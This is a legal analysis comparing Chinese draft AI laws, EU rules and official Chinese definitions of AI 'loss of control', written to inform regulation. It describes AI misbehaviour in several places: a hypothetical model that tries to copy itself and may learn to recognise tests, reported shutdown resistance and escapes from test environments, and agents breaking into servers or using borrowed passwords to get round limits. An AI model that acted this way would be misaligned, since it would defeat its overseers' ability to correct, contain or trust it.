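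The law could therefore make the AI an additional defendant and let the victim sue the company for whatever the AI could not pay. The AI would still lose its own wealth if it caused harm, so it would still have a reason to avoid causing harm. But the company would be liable for a system that it might no longer be allowed to delete. Huang Chenchen bases a producer's duty to disable a dangerous product on the producer's continuing control, which the company would no longer have. It would be fairer to base the company's liability on its decision to train and release the system, because it did control that decision.

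## The scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law

Administrative lawyers can regulate a company while it is still building or selling its system. They have four main tools:

- A *permit* (行政许可) is a regulator's approval, without which the activity is illegal.
- A *filing* (备案) gives the regulator information and in principle requires no approval.
- An *assessment* is an examination of the system by the company or an outside body, which records the results.
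- A *continuing duty*, such as keeping logs or reporting accidents, lasts as long as the company offers the system, and breaches can lead to fines.

A filing can work much like a permit in practice. The existing rules on generative AI, for example, require registration before release, so a regulator that can delay registration can also delay the product. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that the register, kept by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had more than 2,500 entries by August 2024.

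These rules cover particular kinds of service, and China has no general AI law. Two groups of scholars have drafted possible versions of one. Their drafts have no legal force, and their influence is hard to predict. Graham Webster recalls in Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, drafted a data protection law in 2005. The law that took effect in 2021 contained little of their text.

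### The model law and its negative list

A CASS team led by Zhou Hui published the first draft in August 2023. DigiChina translated it as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Article 4 states the principle that people must be able to "continuously supervise and control AI". Most of the other articles are about procedure.

The main regulatory tool is a negative list (负面清单), a device China already uses for foreign investment. A company needs a permit before it develops or provides any AI product on the list, while other products require only a filing. To get a permit, the company must be a Chinese legal person with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must also have an emergency plan, "safe and controllable" technical safeguards and specialists in human supervision. Once the regulator accepts a complete application, it has 45 days to decide and can extend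 this by ten days.

The draft does not include the list. Under Article 23, the regulator would compile it by considering how important a type of AI is and how much harm would follow if it were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized". These are all things people do to a system. The wording closely follows the Data Security Law's test for classifying data. That test suits data better than AI because data cannot do anything by itself. A model that pursued a goal its makers did not intend would not clearly meet this part of the test, although the regulator could still list it as important. In the terms the computer scientist Zhao proposes, the test covers security and largely omits safety.

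The regulator would be a new National AI Office. Mingli Shi, another contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, explains that the drafters wanted to avoid "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水), a Chinese expression for several authorities fighting over the same subject. Data protection has this problem even though the law assigns one agency to coordinate. Shi therefore thinks that the new office would need its own powers to investigate and enforce, and that existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

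Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. These developers must manage risks to national security and the public, stop serving customers who seriously break the law, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. In a later paper, *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* ("Platform Governance of Safety Risks from AI Foundation Models", 2024), Zhou Hui lists the weaknesses of companies that govern their own models, including abstract ethical rules, too little computing power for tests and a bias towards their own interests. Having outsiders on the supervisory body might reduce that bias, but the company would set the body up, and Article 43 gives it no power to stop training.

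Article 50, the provision closest to an off-switch, requires providers to ensure that people can intervene or take over "at any time" while a system is running. It applies only to products on the negative list, so the general principle of human control becomes a specific duty only for those products.

Serious breaches carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of a company's annual revenue. The article that sets these fines covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but not Article 33, which requires safety tests before release. This is probably a numbering error, since Article 51 lists the regulator's own tasks. But as the draft is written, a company would not risk these fines for skipping the tests.

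The drafters have revised the text several times. Government advisers on AI legislation helped write version 2.0, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Wang and colleagues report that this version added a committee of ethics experts, duties for state bodies and tax benefits for investment in AI safety. Version 3.0 followed in June 2025. According to *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, it keeps the negative list but adds rights for users, protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" that limits the liability of generative AI companies. Whistleblower protection may be the most useful of these additions against catastrophic risk, because an engineer may know about an alarming test result that the company has not reported.

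### The rival draft of 2024

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a draft law proposed in March 2024. Most of its seven drafters teach at law schools, among them Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. The draft would leave supervision to existing departments, coordinated by a national mechanism, rather than create a new regulator. It has no negative list and would require a permit only where another law already does.

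The strictest duties would apply to "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". A company would have seven working days to register a system after the authorities designate it as critical. It would then have to assess the risks every year, appoint a person responsible for safety, tell users about dangers and prepare an emergency plan. Regulators would carry out random inspections and hold drills.

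The drafters leave the level for foundation models open. They also don't make clear whether a model must be large by all three measures. If it must, an unreleased model could never be critical, however capable, because its scale of use would be zero.

Article 77 is the provision closest to alignment research. It requires developers of general AI to ensure safety "through value alignment and other technical means". They must also assess safety regularly, based on the system's risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator. The Chinese term for general AI (通用人工智能) can also mean human-level AI, but the draft defines it as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can use in several fields. Current chatbots meet this definition, so the duty would apply to their developers.

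Article 77 relies on a technique that researchers have not perfected, and Chinese legal writers use "value alignment" in several senses. A company might claim to comply because its model avoids forbidden political topics, but that would be little evidence of whether the model hides its failures. The duty to test capabilities and report the results is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the tests took place.

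Article 95 then excludes "AI scientific research activities" and "Free and open-source AI" from the whole law.

The two drafts also differ on compensation. Under the model law, any developer or provider that breached its duties and caused harm would have to compensate the victim unless it proved it was not at fault. The rival draft would put this burden of proof only on providers of critical AI. Both would let an effective compliance programme reduce or remove penalties, as Yu Chong proposes for criminal cases.

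### One frontier model under both drafts

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a large general-purpose model. During a laboratory test, the model tries to copy itself to another server. The engineers train it until it stops doing this in tests, but they cannot tell whether it has lost the tendency or has learned to recognise a test. The company then sells access to the model. A few months later, it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download them for free.

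| Stage | Model law 1.0, if the model is on the list | Model law 1.0, if it is not | Scholars' draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Permit before work starts | No permit, but an outside body supervises | Value alignment and safety assessments, unless training counts as research |
| Copying attempt in the laboratory | No clear duty to tell the regulator | No clear duty to tell the regulator | Report if it is a "major" incident, unless the research exemption applies |
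| Sale of access | Permit, and people must be able to take over | Filing within ten working days after release | Risk assessment before release, with extra duties if the model is critical |
| Free publication of the weights | Permit | Filing | Outside the law |

The permit is the only measure in either draft that would routinely let a regulator stop the model before training. But the model would not exist yet, so the company could describe only its plans and precautions. The regulator would learn more when the company applied to sell access, because there would be test results by then. That application must include a safety assessment, but the draft does not require the original test logs. If the company reported only that the model had passed its final tests, officials might never learn of the copying attempt. They would also have at most 55 days to look for a behaviour that the company's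 own engineers could not rule out.

The model law is surprisingly weak on incidents in the laboratory. Under Article 34, a developer that has a safety incident must notify the providers that offer its AI to customers, and the providers must notify the regulator. Before release, there may be no provider to notify the regulator. A company that already sells other models might count as a provider, but the article is unclear on this. The scholars' draft is better because it requires both developers and providers to report major incidents. A developer could still argue that a failed copying attempt was not major, or that its work was exempt research.

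If the AI model is not on the negative list, the model law would probably catch the danger only if the outside supervisors raised the alarm or someone recognised a threat to national security. Such a threat would trigger a separate security review, which also covers research. The filing would come too late, because the company could submit it up to ten working days after release. The existing security assessment for public chatbots would still apply, but Zhang Linghan writes that the rules behind it mainly concern the content these chatbots produce.

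Under the scholars' draft, the regulator might receive a worrying assessment before a model is released, but it could not refuse permission because the company does not need any. Officials could argue that a company with an unsafe model had failed to "ensure safety" under Article 77 and order it to correct the problem. They would have to act quickly, because the company could release the model without waiting for a reply.

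The two drafts differ most on publishing a model's weights. The model law has no exception for open models. Since a company cannot take over downloaded copies, a strict reading of Article 50 would prevent any model on the negative list from being open. Under the scholars' draft, by contrast, a company that planned from the start to publish its model free of charge could argue that none of the duties applied to it. That would be a large gap in China. Phoenix New Media's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* ("China Fits AI with a 'Safety Valve'", 2026) cites research by MIT and the AI platform Hugging Face in which Chinese open models had 17.1 per cent of global downloads over a year, ahead of American ones with 15.8 per cent.

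Qiheng Chen, in Webster and Zhou's forum, criticises the model law for treating open models like any others, because their developers may be researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work. This is a good argument for exempting a university laboratory, but a much weaker one for exempting a large company whose model could help people attack computer networks.

### The European comparison

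The European Union's AI Act exempts small open models from some duties but does not exempt the most capable ones. It calls the most capable models general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The company developing such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

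If the Hangzhou company planned to offer its model in Europe and training passed the threshold, the Commission would probably learn of the model before release, and publishing the weights would not end the company's duties. The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control related to alignment, so the company could hardly treat the laboratory incident as irrelevant. But Europe does not require a permit, and the company would do most of the assessment itself. The duties also apply only to models offered in the EU, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

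Chinese jurists often describe European regulation as too strict. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* ("Paternalistic Control, Night-Watchman Care and Companion Regulation", 2025), Ling Bin and Ma Runyi of Peking University call the European approach paternalistic and contrast it with a "companion" model that they find in China and Britain. The CASS model law does not fit this contrast, because the permit it requires before training is stricter than anything the EU requires for frontier models. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI Legislation: European Experience and China's Path", 2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei propose a clear minimum safety standard but warn against treating every problem as a matter of *anquan*. The scholars' draft is closer to their advice, although its exemption for open models leaves a gap in the minimum standard.

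### Where legislation stands in late 2026

According to Wang and colleagues, the State Council, China's central government, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that AI legislation was also in the National People's Congress's plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft had appeared.

Meanwhile, the legislature has added one article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Legal 500 points out that the article gives later AI rules a basis in statute but sets no detailed duties for companies. It therefore would not have immediately changed anything for the company in Hangzhou.

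On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said that the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to Accelerate Basic and Comprehensive AI Legislation", 2026). Phoenix adds that Wang promised companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try new products under supervision. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If they had to do so before release, this would close the reporting gap in the model law.

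Three days later, the legislature's standing committee ended its session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the measures the committee adopted, which include a law on Antarctic activities and the ratification of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

### Reasons for going step by step

Zhang Linghan helped write a 2024 draft of a complete AI law, but she also defends making smaller rules first. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes this approach as "small, fast and targeted". China regulated recommendation algorithms when people worried about opaque platforms, then deepfakes, then generative AI, and in 2026 chatbots that imitate human companions. Each measure built on earlier ones and responded to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Zhang regards this as a transition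 towards a more comprehensive law, which is consistent with her work on the draft.

Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University give a related reason in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Hospitals, banks and car makers use AI in different ways and face different risks, so rules for each sector can be more precise than a general law. Courts, local legislatures and pilot schemes can also show what works before the whole country adopts it. Over the next three to five years, Zhi and Dai propose turning some existing rules on registration and safety assessment into higher-level law to give them more force. They also propose clarifying who is liable and setting safety "red lines".

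Another worry, expressed in the title of Chen Jidong's article *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* (2026), is that technology changes faster than statutes. This is a strong objection to writing technical thresholds into a statute, since a computing limit that covers only a few models today may cover hundreds in a few years. It applies less to a general duty to test and report, which can stay the same while regulators update the tests. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, also favours a tailored approach and has set new priorities while largely keeping to earlier policy. Wang's view may matter more than any professor's because the commission works on bills.

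The gradual approach suits harms that are frequent and visible. If a rule on deepfakes is too weak, regulators will see more fraud and can amend the rule. The approach suits catastrophic risk less well, since the first clear case might be the disaster itself. At first, only the company can observe warning signs such as the copying attempt in Hangzhou. A regulator that intends to respond to observable risks therefore needs early access to what developers observe. A duty to report laboratory incidents would be a small, targeted rule that China could introduce without waiting for a comprehensive law.

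One existing measure may already apply to some models before release. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that outside experts must review activities on a high-risk list, which includes technology with highly autonomous decision-making. How much the review helps depends on whether the experts test the system or only read the company's application.

Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* ("Local AI Legislation Explores the Way", 2026) presents local experiments in AI legislation as useful preparation for national safety rules. But Wang and colleagues found that earlier provincial rules mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted local industry.

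Other jurists want a general law soon. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility", 2024), Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and five others, including drafters from both groups, argue that China needs one and can write it. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the Purpose of AI Legislation around Trust"), says that scattered rules leave gaps and sometimes regulate the same thing twice. Wang would organise a law around trust, and Sun Xiaoxia rejects risk as the starting point and proposes another.

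Courts face a similar problem. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang 2026), a *South China Morning Post* report, quotes warnings that the lack of a unified framework makes such cases harder. In its main example, however, a Hangzhou court applied ordinary labour law. A company told a man that AI could replace him, then fired him when he refused a pay cut, and he won his case. Existing law can often deal with harm to an identifiable worker or customer. A general AI law would add more where nobody has been harmed yet and so nobody can sue.

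### State control and individual rights

Hung Chin-fu, a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, sees the amended Cybersecurity Law as an extension of state power. In *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》* ("A Critique of China's Inclusion of AI in the Cybersecurity Law", 2026), Hung argues that Article 20 grants no rights to privacy, information or a remedy. Hung compares phrases such as "strengthen risk monitoring" to a blank cheque because they set no limits on officials. Since Chinese regulators already count political deviation as a risk, they could use safety supervision to control what models output. Hung also fears that public investment in training data and computing power will support surveillance.

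The best reply is that a single article need not contain every protection. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already gives people rights over their data, including some protection against automated decisions. The scholars' draft would also let people seriously affected by an AI decision demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and ask for a human to take part in a new one. They could sue a company that refused. Government bodies could use AI decisions only "as a reference". Since Article 20 sets no detailed duties, it also gives officials fewer new powers than Hung suggests.

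This answers part of the criticism, but the scholars' draft is not law, and existing rights help only if someone enforces them. In 2023 the lawyer Hunter Dorwart wrote in Webster and Zhou's forum that, to his knowledge, nobody had enforced the data protection law's provisions on automated decisions. Most of the proposed rights are rights against companies. If a government body broke the scholars' law, its own superiors or the AI regulators would order it to stop, so one part of the state would supervise another.

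Hung is therefore more persuasive about the lack of outside checks on the state than about the absence of rights in one article. The lack of checks could also make AI less safe. Under the model law, the result of a national security review is final, so people who thought the reviewers had overlooked a danger probably could not challenge the result in court.

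## Loss of control: from official scenario to legal definition

None of the scholars' drafts is law, so for now the government's texts are a better guide to what China officially means by loss of control (失控). Officials first published an explicit scenario in September 2024, and a legal scholar proposed a definition fifteen months later.

### The scenario in two versions

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes cybersecurity standards in China, including many of those for AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) mostly lists familiar problems, such as biased data, invented facts, leaks and interrupted chip supplies. The last risk it lists is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future, acquiring outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and trying to seize control from people.

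Most of this list matches the argument from instrumental convergence. Self-awareness is the odd item, because none of the others requires a mind.

Version 1.0 proposes little to counter uncontrollable AI. The table at the end, which matches risks with technical responses, lists only one for this risk, that systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help if a power company's software failed, but a model that copied itself might not be working in any of those areas. Separate guidelines tell developers to find reliable alignment algorithms so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. This arguably covers uncontrollable AI, which version 1.0 classes as an ethical risk.

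In version 2.0, from September 2025, the scenario begins with a sudden and unexpected leap in the AI's intelligence. The drafters also added a principle of trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control, which aims to prevent risks that threaten human survival. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in governance logic because the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also see growing concern about loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's unwavering focus on content.

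The official wording is only that such a leap cannot be ruled out, and researchers disagree about how likely it is. If it is possible, it could make version 2.0's risk grades unreliable. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version grades AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A model whose intelligence leapt during training could outgrow its grade before the next test.

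### Agents and Xi Jinping's speech

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents that treat loss of control as a present problem. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控), privacy leaks and unauthorised actions among the risks that agents have already brought. Loss of control in this sense is a much smaller event than a struggle with humanity for power, and would probably include an agent deleting the wrong files.

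The guidelines divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone, but they don't assign particular decisions to these classes. A shop's purchasing agent, for example, might compare prices by itself, ask before placing a large order and never sign a lease. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. These rights do little for a user who learns of a purchase after the agent has paid, so the guidelines would need rules on when the agent must inform the user and which actions it must be able to undo. The bilingual text published by Sinocism shows that the ministries also want better tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour.

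Control also has a commercial meaning in the guidelines. They promote compatibility with domestic operating systems, and PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the guidelines came out about two weeks after the authorities blocked a foreign purchase of the agent developer Manus.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think American fears about agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. In their view, people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can switch it off. This is a sensible reply to the idea that an agent will automatically have the resources it needs. But it assumes that the limits hold, and alignment researchers argue that a capable system may have reason to get around them, for example by using a colleague's password to gain access its owner didn't give it.

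At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and for efforts to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He did not propose slowing AI down, and most of the speech was about development, open source and aid to poorer countries. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a commentator describes human control as the Party's precondition for a society in which people work closely with intelligent machines.

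### Which texts bind companies

These texts differ greatly in legal force.

| Text | Treatment of loss of control | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Not among the main criteria for approval | Binding on providers |
| Framework 1.0 and 2.0, 2024 and 2025 | Scenario, and in 2.0 a principle | Guidance |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | General support for risk monitoring and safety supervision | Binding, but without detailed duties |
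| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | A risk to prevent | Policy, which later rules may make binding |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Political |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the Interim Measures require providers to show that their models uphold core socialist values, do not discriminate, respect people's rights and are adequately reliable. A company could pass this assessment without testing whether its model resists shutdown. The main exception may be the ethics review of highly autonomous systems.

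Non-binding texts can still matter, because regulators can make a voluntary standard nearly compulsory by using it to judge applications. Regulators also repeat political leaders' language. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. The Cyberspace Administration cited those words when it explained the agent guidelines a year later, and Xi repeated them in Shanghai. In February 2025 the government also added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. These developments make a binding rule on loss of control more likely, but its drafters will have to define the term.

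### Li Qiang's definition

Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law, proposed a definition of loss of control in December 2025 in the glossary published by Tsinghua CISS. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and built one from ordinary usage and Framework 2.0. Under this definition, control is lost if an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if "humans are unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation".

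The word "or" makes Li's definition very broad. The program that drove its boat in circles in CoastRunners had departed from its designers' objective, so it was out of control under this definition, although anyone could have switched it off. The same is true of a chatbot that invents a court case. A trading program that does exactly what its owner wants but acts too fast for anyone to intervene is also out of control, because people cannot supervise it effectively.

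A good reason to include both conditions is that a system is dangerous mainly when it departs from its goals and nobody can correct it. Either condition alone is a warning that only one safeguard remains. But if either alone counted as "loss of control", a law that attached a heavy penalty or an emergency power to the term would apply to ordinary software faults.

The definition also does not specify whose objectives and whose intervention count. If a thief steals a model and runs it on his own computers, the developer can no longer intervene but the thief can. A statute would have to specify whether it means the developer, the operator, the user or the state.

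Western rules are often vague here too. The EU's AI Act and American and OECD guidance use the term "human oversight", but Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that requirements for it may codify inconsistent ideas of "oversight" and "control".

### Two tests made for armed groups

Li borrows two tests from international law to make "control" more precise. Courts developed them to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of fighters who are not formally its soldiers. Li briefly defines both tests and suggests that they could apply by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group.

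*Effective control* comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and helped choose their targets. The Court held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the rebels, but not for the Contras' killings and other abuses. For that, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States effectively controlled the particular operations in which the abuses happened.

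*Overall control* comes from the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted of crimes against civilians and prisoners. Some of the charges required the war in Bosnia to be international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. In 1999 the appeal judges held that the *Nicaragua* test was too strict for an organised army. A state had overall control of such a group if it financed, trained or equipped the group and also helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, even if it did not order each attack.

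The International Court of Justice rejected the looser "overall control" test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide. It accepted that this test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international. Under the strict test, the court accepted either instructions or effective control over each operation. Li's version of the strict test is narrower, because it requires proof of direct orders for the acts in question.

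In the earlier example, an agent breaks into a server to collect a competitor's prices. The company using the agent never ordered the break-in, so under Li's version of effective control, the company did not control that act. But it did not order the agent's lawful steps either, such as opening a web page or writing a query. People use agents so that they can give a goal and leave the steps to the software. Under this test, nearly everything an agent does is uncontrolled, even if its user is watching and has a working stop button.

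The overall control test has the opposite defect of being too loose. The company easily passes, because it trained the agent, pays for its computing power, gave it tools and plans its tasks. The company would still pass if the agent had learned to ignore the stop button, as long as the company kept supplying the agent and giving it work. The borrowed tests, strict or loose, don't measure whether people can intervene, which is what Li's own definition is about.

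This happens because the courts were asking whose act it was, not whether anyone could have stopped it. The Contras depended heavily on American aid, and the United States could have pressured them by withholding it, but this did not make their abuses American acts. A strict test was also less harmful in those cases than it would be for AI, because the fighters remained responsible for what they did. Tadić was sentenced to twenty years in prison. If a court finds that a company did not control its AI agent, there may be nobody left to hold responsible. A strict test would also give companies a reason to make their instructions vaguer.

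Another part of international criminal law fits better. A military commander can be guilty of failing to stop crimes he did not order if he had "effective control" over the subordinates who committed them, which here means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. For AI, the question would be whether the company could in fact have detected and stopped the break-in, which engineers can test in advance. Punishment would have no obvious equivalent, but a duty to correct the system could take its place.

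Li's comparison still helps separate control over a system in general from control over a particular act. A developer usually has more control over the system, and a user who approves each step has more control over particular acts, so the law could give them different duties.

### Weapons knowledge and the international definition

Li also includes the passage from Framework 2.0 that applies the term "loss of control" to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The official English text of version 1.0 called this risk the "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" and listed it well apart from uncontrollable AI.

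This item does not fit Li's own definition. A model that helps a terrorist may be pursuing the goal its user gave it, and the user can stop it at any time. In the Chinese phrase, the authorities that try to keep such weapons from spreading lose control of the knowledge. Chinese speakers can naturally use *shikong* for this, much as an English speaker might say that an epidemic is out of control. But the two kinds of loss of control need different remedies. Removing dangerous texts from the training data makes a model less useful to terrorists but does nothing to stop it from resisting shutdown.

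The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses a much narrower definition. Its February 2026 edition lists loss of control among malfunctions and discusses weapons under malicious use. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. ASIS International adds the definition's other element, that regaining control may be very costly or impossible. The definition therefore excludes a stolen model that its thief controls.

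The definitions give different answers in ordinary cases:

| Case | Departs from intended goals (Li) | People cannot intervene (Li) | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game program steers its boat in circles | Yes | No | No |
| An agent breaks into a server, and its user stops it the next day | Yes | No, though the user was late | No |
| A trading program works as intended but too fast for anyone to step in | No | Yes | No, if its owner can shut it down afterwards |
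| A model copies itself to machines that nobody can find | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use an obedient model to design a weapon | No | No | No, this is malicious use |

According to Computer Weekly, the report concluded in February that AI systems could not yet bring about such scenarios, and that evidence was too limited to tell when or how they might. Several models escaped their test environments later in 2026, but the developers and testers could still shut them down, so these events were loss of control in Li's sense and not in the report's.

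For a lawyer, the narrow definition has a serious drawback. If a company had to report loss of control only once control was very costly or impossible to regain, the report would come too late to be of much use. Under Li's definition, the regulator would receive a report about the break-in, but also one for every chatbot that invented a fact. Apollo Research offers a solution by dividing loss of control into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, depending on how severe and lasting the harm is. A statute could require developers to record deviations and quickly report the more serious ones, and it could reserve emergency powers for events that threaten to become irreversible.

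### Designing for an AI "Chernobyl"

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, reasons backwards from the worst outcome, which he calls an AI "Chernobyl". In it, values, science and social order collapse after AI breaks free of human control. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025) argues that ordinary risk management looks at how a danger develops and what harm it does. For AI, he would add one stage before these and one after. Regulators should first study the peculiarities of the system itself, such as decisions that nobody can explain. After an accident, they should consider its effects on later generations.

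Weng would have designers treat this worst case as certain to happen, not as an event of low probability. From this he derives several precautions:

- Important systems would have a physical cut-off that is independent of the software, like a circuit breaker.
- Cities would keep a simple offline version of their management system, so that water and electricity continued if the advanced version failed.
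- Developers would prepare at least three technically different responses to the same fault, because identical safeguards can all fail together.
- Models able to write code by themselves would count as high-risk and undergo a monthly audit.
- If any region detected an extreme danger, it could force similar systems worldwide to freeze certain functions until they passed a safety assessment.
- Development teams would be liable for life for extreme harm that their systems caused.

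Assuming the worst is useful for designing a safeguard, but not for deciding how much safety is worth. Engineers who design a reactor's containment assume that a major pipe will break, because the containment has to work when that happens. Suppose, however, that a legislator is weighing precautions against a disaster that would cost 10 trillion yuan. If the disaster were certain, a precaution that prevented it would be worth up to 10 trillion. If its probability were one in a thousand, the same precaution would be worth about 10 billion, or somewhat more to a cautious society. Weng's assumption removes this difference, so it cannot help the legislator choose between an expensive safeguard and a ban. Switching a system off can also be dangerous, for example when a hospital's patients depend on it. The offline version is Weng's best answer to that problem.

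The measures vary in quality. Offline backups and independent cut-offs are practical, at least for systems that run in known places, but they would not stop a model whose weights anyone can download. The rule on code now covers nearly every leading general-purpose model, so monthly audits would need far more auditors than Weng seems to expect. He also wants an ethical review module that the AI cannot bypass, which assumes that much of the alignment problem is already solved. The worldwide freeze would require governments to let a foreign authority disable their systems, and a false alarm could do great damage.

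Lifelong liability has a precedent in China, where the people in charge of a construction project are responsible for its quality throughout the building's design life. But other companies retrain and modify an AI model after release, whereas a building changes little once built. Lifelong liability would also give engineers a lasting reason to keep quiet about faults.

Weng uses Chernobyl as a metaphor and says little about the accident. The history of the accident supports his demand for transparency better than his demand for punishment. The reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, after operators had disabled protective systems. Soviet specialists already knew that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but they had not properly warned the operators.

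### What Chinese developers test

Framework 2.0 asks developers to test regularly whether their models pose a risk of loss of control. It is hard to tell how many developers do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, drafted the voluntary safety commitments of December 2024. By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen from 17 to 22, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance"), and 18 companies had disclosed what they were doing on six subjects, including research on frontier safety.

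CAICT also concedes that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate. The concession is credible because CAICT helps run the commitments and has reason to present them favourably. It describes the danger in terms familiar from alignment research, citing Palisade's shutdown tests, in which o3 resisted in 7 of 100 trials. But the report's examples of ways to detect a model that only pretends to comply come from foreign groups, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. The safety benchmark run by China's AI industry alliance covers content, data security and ethics.

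Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks but did not publish the results. Other companies may also be testing in private. Without published results, outsiders can't judge how hard such tests were, and other developers can't use them to find the same fault. In August 2026 a British government institute found Moonshot's Kimi K3 getting around the limits of a test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

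Some Western rules go further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must assess four listed risks, including loss of control. Regulators can check a company's conduct against its published policy, although publishing a policy does not prove that the tests are good.

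Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require tests for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers keep written safety policies. Before it had a finished product to sell, a company would have to decide which test results would trigger stronger safeguards.

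## Value alignment in Chinese and Western law journals

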